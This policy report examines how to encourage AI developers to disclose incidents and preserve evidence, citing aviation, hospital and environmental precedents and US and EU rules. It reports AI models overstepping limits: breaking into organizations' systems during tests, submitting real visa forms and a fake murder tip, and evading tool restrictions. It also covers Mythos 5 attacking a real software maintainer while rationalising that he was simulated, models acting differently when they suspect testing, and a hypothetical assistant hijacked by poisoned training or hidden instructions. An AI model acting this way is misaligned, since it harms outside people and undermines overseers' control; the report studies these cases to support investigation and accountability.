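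The law doesn't isolate the effect of milder treatment, though. It also made reporting compulsory and introduced fines for people who failed to report, so it raised F while lowering R. Naviair also promoted the new system to its staff, and a controller may have reported because managers had asked and seemed likely to act on the reports. Reason had found that people stay silent when they expect nothing to come of a report. The figures also don't show whether accidents became less likely, because serious accidents are too rare in a small country for a few years of data to reveal a change.

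### What candor cost a hospital

Hospitals often fear that admitting a mistake will bring a lawsuit, but the University of Michigan Health System began admitting mistakes in 2001. When a patient or staff member reported an injury, the hospital investigated. If it decided that the care had been at fault, it explained what had happened, apologized and offered compensation. Patients could still sue the hospital.

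*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010), by Allen Kachalia and colleagues, compared malpractice claims before and after the program began, using data from 1995 to 2007.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient visits | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient visits | 2.13 | 0.75 |
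| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

The hospital's total liability costs, adjusted for the number of patients, also fell by about 59 percent. In the model's terms, the hospital may have overestimated R. Companies whose lawyers advise them to disclose as little as possible could be making the same mistake.

The researchers cautioned that their design couldn't prove that the program caused the fall, because malpractice claims were declining across Michigan toward the end of the period. The study measured claims, not how often doctors and nurses reported errors, so it provides little evidence on whether staff became more candid or patients safer. A robotaxi company also has less to gain from an apology than the hospital, which was dealing with patients it had treated and might treat again. Cruise's car dragged a stranger, and the company's most urgent problem was a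 regulator.

### Factories that expected an inspector

Evidence on companies and regulators comes mainly from American environmental law. Since 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had an Audit Policy that reduces or waives penalties for facilities that promptly disclose their own violations, correct them and take steps to prevent more. The agency also says it generally won't recommend criminal prosecution of these facilities. The policy excludes repeated violations and any that caused serious harm or may have created an imminent danger. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003.

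Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if inspectors had recently visited, if the authorities had recently taken action against them, or if the EPA had singled out their industry for extra scrutiny. That supports the view that companies report when they think they will get caught. But facilities also disclosed more where they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed, so the study also supports the view that milder treatment encourages reporting.

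The effects of leniency and the threat of detection are hard to separate in the EPA's own campaigns. Toffel and Short quote a letter in which the agency invited small steel mills to report violations in return for leniency under the Audit Policy, before it and the states increased inspections. An inspection can also lead to disclosure without frightening anyone, because a manager may learn from the inspector that a practice is illegal. Inspectors also tend to visit factories they already suspect, and those factories may have more to disclose.

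Not every study found that enforcement increases disclosure. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compares 551 companies that used the Audit Policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 others that the authorities had caught breaking environmental laws. It found no detectable effect of inspections or enforcement on disclosure. The choice of comparison group may partly explain this result. Inspectors had presumably visited many of the companies they caught, so the two groups might have similar inspection records even if inspections prompted the other companies to disclose.

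Research on company accounts suggests more clearly that punishment reduces reporting. *Coming Forward* follows more than 2,500 public companies, 170 of which voluntarily corrected misreported earnings, over eight years. Companies were less likely to make corrections in response to formal sanctions from regulators, and more likely to do so in response to informal pressure from others in their industry. A company that corrects past earnings admits that it misled its shareholders, so a correction may be a better parallel to an AI incident than a late environmental form. However, sanctioned companies may differ from the rest in other ways, and 170 companies is a small sample for judging what led them to make corrections.

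Together, the studies weigh against the general claim that fear of punishment stops companies from reporting. The threat of an inspection seems to have led some factories to report violations, though probably partly because the EPA also offered them a discount on penalties. If a regulator shuts programs down without getting better at finding hidden incidents, companies will fear punishment but won't have that reason to report.

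### Whether more reports mean more safety

A scheme can attract many reports and still miss the important ones. *Big field, small potatoes* compares the violations that companies disclosed under the Audit Policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor and more likely to involve failing to report something than releasing pollution. The study of 551 disclosing companies found the same pattern. This may be because companies commit more paperwork violations than serious ones, but they may also be less willing to disclose a leak than a missing form.

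A company has a reason to disclose minor violations. Toffel and Short found that regulators gave less scrutiny to facilities that had disclosed violations of the Clean Air Act, especially those with good past records. If disclosing a minor violation leads to fewer inspections, it could lower the chance that anyone finds a larger problem. An AI company could do the same by reporting many trivial near misses to the government.

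Toffel and Short nevertheless found some signs of real improvement. Facilities had better compliance records after they disclosed violations, although a facility with fewer inspections also has fewer chances to be cited. Actual pollution is a better measure. In the 2008 version of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short found that abnormal toxic releases fell after disclosure, but only at facilities with clean past records. In the 2011 version, they found better environmental performance among companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves. Those companies may already have been improving, and may have disclosed because they had started to take the rules seriously.

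The aviation schemes exclude accidents, and the EPA's excludes serious harm. They are therefore a reasonable guide to how an AI developer might treat a near miss, but they provide little evidence about what Cruise would have told the DMV if the department had promised leniency after the dragging.

### Anthropic's disclosures of October 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic reported incidents that outsiders might never have discovered. It had started looking for them in July. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs of its Claude models, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Claude had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests, and encourages other developers to carry out similar reviews.

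That review missed a fourth break-in, which happened in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found it in August, after they came across more test records while gathering material to share with METR, the outside research group. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records for signs that a model had reached the internet, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Anthropic found no other cases as serious.

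On October 9 the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers less serious behavior:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

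Anthropic withheld the names of the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Public agencies soon identified themselves. In *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, Aydogan (2026) cites a State Department official who said a model had submitted 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. Hoefer explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form but found the real one when the copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

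Philadelphia's police department reported a more disturbing case. On July 18, a model that was testing randomly selected websites submitted false information to one that collects tips about unsolved murders, posing as someone who might know about a killing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police system flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached the staff who would have checked it. Anthropic discovered the incident on September 28 and told the police on October 7.

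The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic didn't know what its model had done for the first 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the notification. Fear of punishment can't have stopped the company from reporting something it hadn't noticed. It could have affected how hard the company looked, since a company may avoid auditing itself if others can use the findings against it. But Anthropic was searching its records on a very large scale, so inadequate monitoring is a better explanation.

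The White House responded on the day Anthropic published its report. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, would require developers to disclose incidents. The task force called this a national security obligation but named no penalty for companies that did not comply. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the requirement as the task force's first "action" and traced it to the visa applications.

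A few days later the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that they held their first formal meeting on October 15 and did not discuss new laws or rules. They asked Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, to build a system for developers to report breaches and other problems.

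The simple model doesn't explain Anthropic's disclosure very well. The police had treated the tip as spam and apparently didn't know that an AI model had sent it, so the chance of discovery looks low. Yet Anthropic reported the tip, along with cases it considered much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It may have expected little punishment, or thought that a leak would badly damage a company that presents itself as careful about safety. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives a company legal reasons not to withhold bad news. Its review began after a rival had come forward, which resembles the peer pressure that made companies more willing to correct their earnings.

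No authority halted Anthropic's models or fined the company over its October disclosures. The company itself stopped the automated testing process that had produced the tip, and turned off Claude's internet access in all internal tests until it could show that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior. By contrast, the government had shut down two of Anthropic's models in June over a flaw that Amazon's researchers had found. The dangers were different, but an executive comparing the two episodes could reasonably conclude that reporting one's own failures is safer than waiting for someone else to find them.

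The episode may also discourage companies from reporting. Anthropic published more than it had to, and public criticism and a new obligation for the whole industry followed. A competitor that found a similar false tip in its logs and said nothing would have avoided both. A duty to report does little to weaken the incentive to stay silent unless the government can find hidden incidents or companies believe it can.

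### Whether later disclosures changed

Anthropic published another report after the reaction, but this is poor evidence that the reaction had no effect. The report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 23, 2026), examines tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. The institute had made the incident public on August 4, and Anthropic had said in September that it planned to analyze it, so even a company that wanted to hide new incidents could have published this report.

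It is too early to tell whether the reaction made companies more or less candid, because less than two months had passed by early December. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in, so some incidents from October and November may still be unnoticed in developers' logs. The task force also changed course in November and urged agencies to limit companies' liability, so any later change in reporting could reflect the threat, the concession or both.

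Even a clear drop in public reports would be hard to interpret. With internet access turned off, Claude should have fewer opportunities to submit forms on real websites, so Anthropic would have fewer such incidents to report. Companies may also report more incidents to the government's new system and publish fewer reports. That could give officials better information but leave rival developers with less.

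The time between discovering an incident and telling the people affected measures candor better than the number of reports does, because it doesn't depend on how often models misbehave. Anthropic took nine days in the Philadelphia case. If developers start taking much longer, or stop giving the date they discovered an incident, that would be a sign that they had become more guarded. This measure still misses incidents that a company never reports.

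## How evidence can be kept when an AI system is stopped

How much evidence survives when a company halts an AI system depends on what the company was already recording and on the order in which its staff act once they notice the problem. Some records that would show the cause of an incident vanish within seconds whether or not anyone halts the system, while others last for years unless somebody deletes them. A company that didn't keep these records may be unable to explain an incident, even if it reports it promptly.

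### What disappears first

Investigators who examine an ordinary computer copy its working memory before its disks, because the memory is lost when the power goes off. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) adapts this rule, known as the order of volatility, to AI systems and lists nine kinds of evidence, starting with the one that disappears soonest.

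| Evidence | What it contains | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory | The model's calculations in progress, on the chips that run it | New calculations overwrite it, sometimes within a single request |
| 2. Assembled context | Everything the model was given to read: system prompt, user's request, retrieved documents | Usually goes when the request ends, unless the company logs it |
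| 3. Tool calls in transit | Messages between the agent and its tools | Go at once, unless the company was recording network traffic |
| 4. Host memory | The current state of the scaffolding and serving programs | Goes when the machine restarts |
| 5. Serving logs | Requests, responses and which model handled them | May never have existed |
| 6. Retrieval store | Documents the system can look up | Changes whenever someone adds, removes or re-indexes documents |
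| 7. Agent traces and memory | Past actions, and notes the agent carries between tasks | Survive only if the scaffolding saves them |
| 8. Weights and checkpoints | The trained model and saved versions of it | Stable for whoever holds them |
| 9. Training data and history | What produced the model, and how | The most stable, but usually only the developer has it |

The table has no separate row for configuration, although Dehghantanha and Homayoun want investigators to freeze it along with the logs. Ezell and colleagues are more specific, asking companies to record the exact version of the model and the system, the random seeds, and the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. They also want the state of each tool recorded before, during and after the agent used it. If an agent bought the wrong thing, for example, an investigator would want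 to know what was in the shopping cart at each stage.

The list also leaves out the staff. Their notes and chat messages can expire like any other log, and people forget or leave. Some people who had seen the Cruise crash refused interviews after the layoffs. It makes sense to interview witnesses in the first few days, well before preserving the model's weights becomes urgent.

Providers often delete serving logs after a fixed period. According to Ezell and colleagues, as of 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, gives the same 30-day default for developers who build on OpenAI's models. Some customers have "zero data retention" terms, under which the provider normally keeps no copy.

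Thirty days is short compared with how long an incident can go unnoticed. Anthropic discovered the false murder tip after 72 days and the January break-in after about seven months. It could do so only because it had kept the transcripts of its own tests. Anthropic says the January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Replaying it would require that version, because the released model might behave differently.

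### What each party can reach

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use one invented incident as an example throughout their paper. A financial advice firm uses another company's model as an assistant that can look up documents, see customers' histories and carry out transactions. Over several weeks, the assistant begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product, and it eventually makes an unauthorized transaction.

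The incident has several plausible causes. Someone may have planted a false document in the retrieval store, hidden instructions in text the assistant read, or corrupted the examples used for fine-tuning, which is extra training for a particular job. The developer may have updated the model, or the check on transactions may have been too weak. Three parties investigate, each with different evidence.

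| Party | What it holds | What it finds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Weights, fine-tuning data, training settings | A link between the steering and corrupted fine-tuning examples | High |
| Firm that deployed it | Prompts, logs, retrieval store, tool traces | The suspect document alone doesn't reproduce the behavior, and the transaction checks ran as configured | Medium |
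| Regulator | Harmful outputs, and whatever the others provide | A pattern of harmful behavior, but not its cause | Low |

The example is invented, and nobody has yet tested the paper's method on a body of real investigations, but the example illustrates a real problem. The firm learns of the harm first, while the developer has the evidence that would best explain it and may not know that anything has happened. The regulator can order a halt but has the least evidence of the three.

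In the example, the regulator also learns that the developer has already updated the model, so the regulator can't test the version that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties a particular behavior to the model version, configuration and retrieved documents behind it. There is no standard way to do this yet. Until there is, a regulator that orders an AI product offline should use the same order to require the developer to keep the exact version that was running.

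### One stop, in order

Suppose a compliance officer at the firm notices the unauthorized transaction at 10 a.m., while the assistant is still talking to clients. A careful stop would go roughly like this:

1. Contain the assistant. The firm revokes the credentials that let it carry out transactions and stops sending it clients' requests, but leaves the machines running. The assistant can no longer move money, and the contents of the machines' memory are still there to copy.
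2. Take snapshots, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. Engineers save the full context of every open conversation, then the machines' memory, then the logs, the retrieval store and the assistant's saved notes. They also turn off automatic deletion. The accelerator memory is probably gone already, because capturing it generally takes equipment or software that somebody installed beforehand.
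3. Hash each copy. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string. If the firm sends the hashes to the regulator that day, anyone can later check whether the files have changed.
4. Record the versions. The firm notes the model's identifier, the system prompt, the settings, and the versions of the scaffolding and tools. It asks the developer to keep the weights it was using that morning and the fine-tuning data.
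5. Restrict access. The originals go into storage where staff can read them but not change them, with a record of who opens them. Engineers repairing the assistant work on copies. Cruise had no such record for its crash photographs.
6. Replay the incident. The developer and the firm run the saved version in isolation, with a fake transaction tool, and change one thing at a time. They might remove the suspect document, then put it back and use the model as it was before fine-tuning. If the steering continues without the document but stops without the fine-tuning, the fine-tuning is the likelier cause.

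A log that is still growing needs a chain of hashes, in which each hash covers the new record and the previous hash:

h(n) = H(h(n−1), r(n))

Here r(n) is the nth record, H is the hash function and h(n) is the resulting hash. If someone alters or removes an old record, every later hash will be different, so anyone who holds a recent hash can detect the change. But a hash can't show that a record was true or complete when it was hashed. If the firm edits a file before hashing it, the hash will match the edited file.

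Replay has a difficulty of its own, which is that a language model's output depends partly on chance. If a fault appears in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the assistant steers clients toward the fraudulent product in 5 percent of conversations, a company that reruns the incident twice and finds nothing has learned little. Twenty replays would still miss the fault about 36 percent of the time, and the company would need 59 replays for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

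### When haste destroys evidence and when delay does harm

If the firm had switched off its machines at 10:01, it would have lost the contents of their memory and any conversations it hadn't logged. The loss would have been limited, because the firm would still have had its logs and documents, and the developer would still have had the weights.

Repairs can destroy more evidence than shutdowns. Deleting a planted document is the obvious fix, but it destroys the best evidence that somebody planted it. If a developer retrains a faulty model and discards the old version, investigators can't replay the incident. In July 2026, OpenAI lost its models' messages to one another because of an ordinary repair. For most systems, requiring a copy before repairs is therefore better than requiring one before shutdowns.

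Waiting to copy everything is dangerous too. While the assistant can still carry out transactions, another client may lose money, and any attacker manipulating it has time to remove the traces. Containment therefore comes first, which means cutting off the assistant's ability to act while leaving the power on. If staff can't do that quickly and people might get hurt, staff should shut everything down and accept the loss of evidence.

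A company can make that choice much easier by recording continuously. Darinor recommends recording in the scaffolding, because it handles everything the model is about to read and every tool call before it runs. If the scaffolding immediately saves each item to storage the agent can't alter, an emergency shutdown loses little except the contents of accelerator memory. Robotaxis already work somewhat like this, recording sensor data as they drive, so parking one destroys little evidence as long as nobody updates its software or overwrites its storage afterward.

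### Britain's replay of its July incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most detailed replay of an incident so far, from its own tests of hacking ability. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that the institute reviewed 122 runs of seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, spread across 10 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) says the attack caused no real-world harm.

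Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise, so the attack may have been a misunderstanding that better information would have prevented. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by running the model again from just before it submitted the code.

They could do so because a model can take in only a limited amount of text. During long tasks, the testing software therefore periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary, which the researchers edited. They first removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. Then they added up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and that the model was on the real internet.

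The researchers used nine versions of the summary, with 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16 additions, and ran each one 25 times, for a total of 225 runs for each of ten models. They let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns. Another AI system simulated its tools' responses, so nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, they stopped and asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

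With about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. Even when they added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

These samples are small. A result of 25 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 89 percent, and 3 out of 25 with a rate anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. But the main result doesn't depend on the exact figures. The model continued when it had the information, so a lack of information can't fully explain the attack.

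The researchers also asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, and found 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers. In 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12 percent, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although the date was correct. All the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, but they lacked the information about its training to test this. So even a government institute working closely with the developer couldn't get the evidence in the last row of the table.

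The study did not replay the original run exactly, because its tools were simulated and its starting summary was more accurate. The researchers also relied heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its decisions.

If Anthropic had deleted Mythos 5 in August, the institute would still have had the transcripts, which record what the model did and the reasons it wrote down. They would have been enough to improve the security of the institute's tests. But nobody could have checked whether the model would stop when given better information, so a simple misunderstanding would have remained a plausible explanation for its behavior.

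Testing another model instead could have been misleading. In a second experiment, the researchers put eight models through 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, while Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent. Someone with only Mythos 5.1 to study might have concluded that the July attack was an anomaly. The low figure isn't entirely reassuring, because the newer Anthropic models more often suspected that their behavior was being tested.

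The investigation began with one company's model, but the second experiment also found a similar weakness in a competitor's. Six of the eight models sometimes tried to deliver malicious code. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 percent of runs, though it usually wrote that its tools' responses were fabricated.

### The American practices

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), published in October, sets out ten voluntary practices. The three agencies handle technical standards, signals intelligence and civilian cybersecurity, respectively. They wrote the practices mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that the practices are aimed especially at unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. Mythos 5, for example,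 ran with its hacking safeguards off in the British test.

The practices cover five stages: preparing for an incident, detecting it, responding, recovering and reporting. The response stage lists collecting, keeping and analyzing evidence first, then limiting and shutting down the unwanted activity. This order doesn't necessarily mean evidence has priority, since the preparation stage includes having ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly. According to Hoefer, the agencies also want logs that are hard to tamper with and a report afterward on what went wrong.

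Two of the precautions the agencies recommend could destroy evidence if a company applies them carelessly. The first is to use single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning computing environments that the company discards after one task. This makes it harder for agents to leave messages for one another, but the company loses any data it hasn't copied. The second is automated enforcement. If software ends a run as soon as a monitor raises an alarm, engineers won't have time to take a snapshot, so the software has to take it.

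A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits, even if no outsider is affected. Behavior caused by an attacker's hidden instructions doesn't by itself qualify. In the example of the financial assistant, nobody could know at 10 a.m. whether there had been an attacker, so the firm would have to save the evidence before deciding how to classify the event.

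### Article 73(6) of the EU's AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Under paragraph 6, the company must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that would alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

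Paragraph 6 doesn't prevent a company from switching the system off, or from altering it after giving notice. The notice gives the authorities a chance to ask for a copy, but paragraph 6 doesn't require the company to make one. The paragraph also applies after the company has reported the incident. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the reporting deadlines are 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days after a death and 15 days otherwise. The evidence in the first four rows of the table would be gone long before these deadlines.

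Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and companies must generally keep those logs for at least six months. Six months is much longer than 30 days, but still slightly too short for an incident like Anthropic's January break-in. GovAI's September 2026 brief also calls for companies to retain data.

Article 18 of the EU AI Act is unusual because it provides for a company's closure. A provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years, and each EU country must set conditions for keeping it available to the authorities if the provider goes bankrupt or stops operating. But the documentation only describes the system and doesn't include a working copy, so nobody could use it to replay an incident.

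None of this has much practical effect yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. Even then, Article 73(6) will not cover many of the systems discussed here. The Act leaves cars mostly to separate vehicle law. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding who gets credit but not giving investment advice, so the assistant in the example might not be covered either.

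### Privacy, cost and theft

Complete logs of the financial assistant would contain everything clients had told it about their money. Removing names may not protect those clients. Sidhu and colleagues note that researchers have shown people can sometimes be identified from supposedly anonymous data. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in the incident report and keeping complete ones for investigators. They also suggest that companies delete logs after a default period, but keep them longer if an incident requires it or if the agent does risky work such as handling money.

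Redaction can remove the sentence that caused the failure, so someone has to see the original. The British institute and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group used redacted ones. This arrangement can work for one incident but would be hard to repeat for thousands.

The privacy objection is much stronger for customers' conversations than for a developer's own tests. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, Anthropic's four break-ins and the British incident all happened during tests. Developers could keep test transcripts for years without keeping any customer's secrets, although the transcripts may include details of strangers whose systems the model reached. Evidence is harder to keep when customers have zero-retention terms. Ezell and colleagues suggest limiting who can get those terms, and a hospital or bank that needs them could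 keep its own logs.

Storing a model and its transcripts is inexpensive. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which costs about $40 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte, a typical monthly price for cloud storage. If the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched averaged one megabyte each, storing them would cost just under $10,000 a month, a trivial amount for a company of that size. Robotaxi video takes far more space, so a company might reasonably keep complete recordings only of crashes, near misses and a sample of ordinary driving.

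Searching records and running replays can cost more than storing the records. In Anthropic's search, for instance, Claude read 9.2 million transcripts. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* that CISA wants federal agencies to plan their logging around whether they could use the logs during an attack. By that standard, a company that saves everything but can't match a response to the model version that produced it has wasted some of the money it spent on storage.

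The most serious objection to keeping a dangerous model is that someone could steal it. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring, and nobody can take the copy back. Under the American practices, companies should pay particular attention to the ways a person, or an agent itself, could copy weights.

Developers can reduce the risk of theft by storing the weights encrypted and offline, and by letting investigators examine the model without sending them a copy. Ezell and colleagues propose on-site access or specially restricted connections. Deletion protects people less if the developer still runs newer models with similar abilities, because a thief would probably prefer one of those.

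These replies are weaker when a company closes, because it may have no staff left to guard the weights or remember how to run them. A regulator could then take custody of a copy, if it can protect one, or let the company destroy the model after investigators have finished their replays. The regulator would have to decide before the last engineers leave.

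## How disclosure could be protected without excusing harm

Saved logs are of little use to an investigator who doesn't know which ones to open. The people who do know usually work for the company with the most to lose, so lawmakers and researchers have looked for incentives for them to speak up, ranging from a smaller fine to a promise that nobody can use the report in court.

These offers differ in whom they protect, from what penalty, and for which conduct, as well as in who holds the report afterward and who may read it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting systems from other industries on seven design choices, including whether the law requires reports and whether reporters stay anonymous.

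### What California and New York promise

California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. A large developer that fails to report faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, though the office can pass them to other officials. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary without the companies' names.

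California therefore offers companies confidentiality, but reporting promptly does not reduce any other penalty, and anyone injured by a company's model can still sue. That is a reasonable bargain for serious harm, but the law covers little else. Apart from some cases where a model deceives its developer, an incident counts only if it caused death, injury or a catastrophe. According to GovAI, California officials said OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face fell below the threshold.

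New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A shorter deadline gets information to officials sooner, but the first report will often be incomplete. The paralegal who wrote Cruise's first report to NHTSA, for example, didn't know about the dragging. A regulator enforcing a 72-hour deadline needs a second report a few weeks later, and a way to tell whether the company withheld something from the first or hadn't found it yet.

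### A privilege that hospitals already use

American hospitals have had stronger protection since Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. To learn from an error, a hospital can write an analysis and send it to a patient safety organization, an outside body that the federal health department has approved. The analysis is then privileged, so courts generally can't admit it as evidence or order the hospital to hand it over. The privilege also applies in disciplinary proceedings. A judge can release the analysis in a criminal case, but only after reading it in private and finding that it contains material evidence of a crime that prosecutors can't reasonably get elsewhere.

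The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record, bills or other original records, even if the hospital sends copies to the organization. It also doesn't cover reports that other laws require the hospital to make to a regulator. So the Act protects what staff say about why an error happened, but a patient's lawyer can still get the evidence that it happened. The Act also bars hospitals from punishing staff who report in good faith.

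This is a better model for AI developers than the pilots' waiver because a hospital can use the privilege after a death, while the waiver excludes accidents. In 2019 the health department's inspector general found that more than half of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and most of those hospitals said its feedback had helped them prevent further harm. The hospitals' own opinion doesn't show that patients became safer.

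### Proposals for AI developers

GovAI's brief recommends that developers report much more than California requires, including near misses as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use of their own models. Several jurisdictions already required incident reports, but the brief points out that the public learned of the year's worst incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that AI agents had breached, and AI firms that chose to disclose them.

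The pilot safe harbor is one of the brief's seven recommendations. The others, which include independent investigations, would make it harder for a company to accept the protection without doing much in return. The law would specify which data developers must keep, and better ways of attributing actions to particular agents would help victims find out whose agent had harmed them. Developers would also have to plan how to fix a failure, and someone would check that they had fixed it.

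The Open Secure AI Alliance's SAFE draft, from August 2026, includes a list of evidence but gives companies no immunity. An alliance couldn't grant much immunity because it can't waive government fines or lawsuits from outsiders. A common list is still useful because people can check a report against it and notice what is missing.

IAPS suggests that developers joining a voluntary reporting scheme pay a deposit, which they would get back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. One advantage over a fine is that the scheme would already have the money if a developer went bankrupt.

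*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) favors combining compulsory, voluntary and public reports. SB 53 already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. A company has less reason to leave something out of its own report if a customer may report it anyway.

### What the White House offered

Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that in October 2026 the Trump administration was relying on the threat of legal liability to make AI companies take safety seriously. The administration's AI task force met on November 12 and discussed limiting liability, but accounts of the meeting disagree about whose liability would be limited.

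The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, says the task force discussed encouraging providers of critical infrastructure to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026), which also draws on Reuters, names banking, energy and emergency services and notes that the task force did not adopt a rule. *Media Monitor*, summarizing a newsletter from the think tank CSIS, likewise describes the beneficiaries as companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks, provided they report incidents and vulnerabilities voluntarily and in good faith.

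But *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that the task force wanted to encourage AI companies to report major incidents. Like Emergent's account, it relies on an anonymous official.

In the July breach, Hugging Face was the victim and OpenAI's models were the attackers. If the advice protects victims, Hugging Face could describe the break-in without worrying that a regulator would penalize it for its security. If the advice protects AI developers, OpenAI could also admit what its models had done. Only protecting developers would do much to make them candid about their own failures, and the evidence for it is weaker.

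A presidential memo dated December 7 gives federal agencies a year to encourage companies to share information about cyber threats, including incidents they have no legal duty to disclose (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*). The agencies are to propose ways to reduce the liability that such reports can create. Companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they reported. An AI developer might be able to use this protection for some incidents, but the memo is meant to gather information about attacks on American companies.

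Even victims may hesitate to rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, an older law that protects companies that share certain threat data. EconoTimes reports that the law was due to expire on December 11, under an extension approved in September. Stan writes that Congress had let the protections lapse in January. Both could be right if the September extension revived them. A company's lawyers have to consider lawsuits that may arrive years later, so they can't rely much on a protection that keeps expiring.

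The table compares the protections whose terms are clearest.

| Protection | Who gets it | From what | For which conduct | Who holds the report | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, company reports | AI developers | Public-records requests, but not fines or lawsuits | Reporting a critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | Officials; the public gets an anonymous yearly summary |
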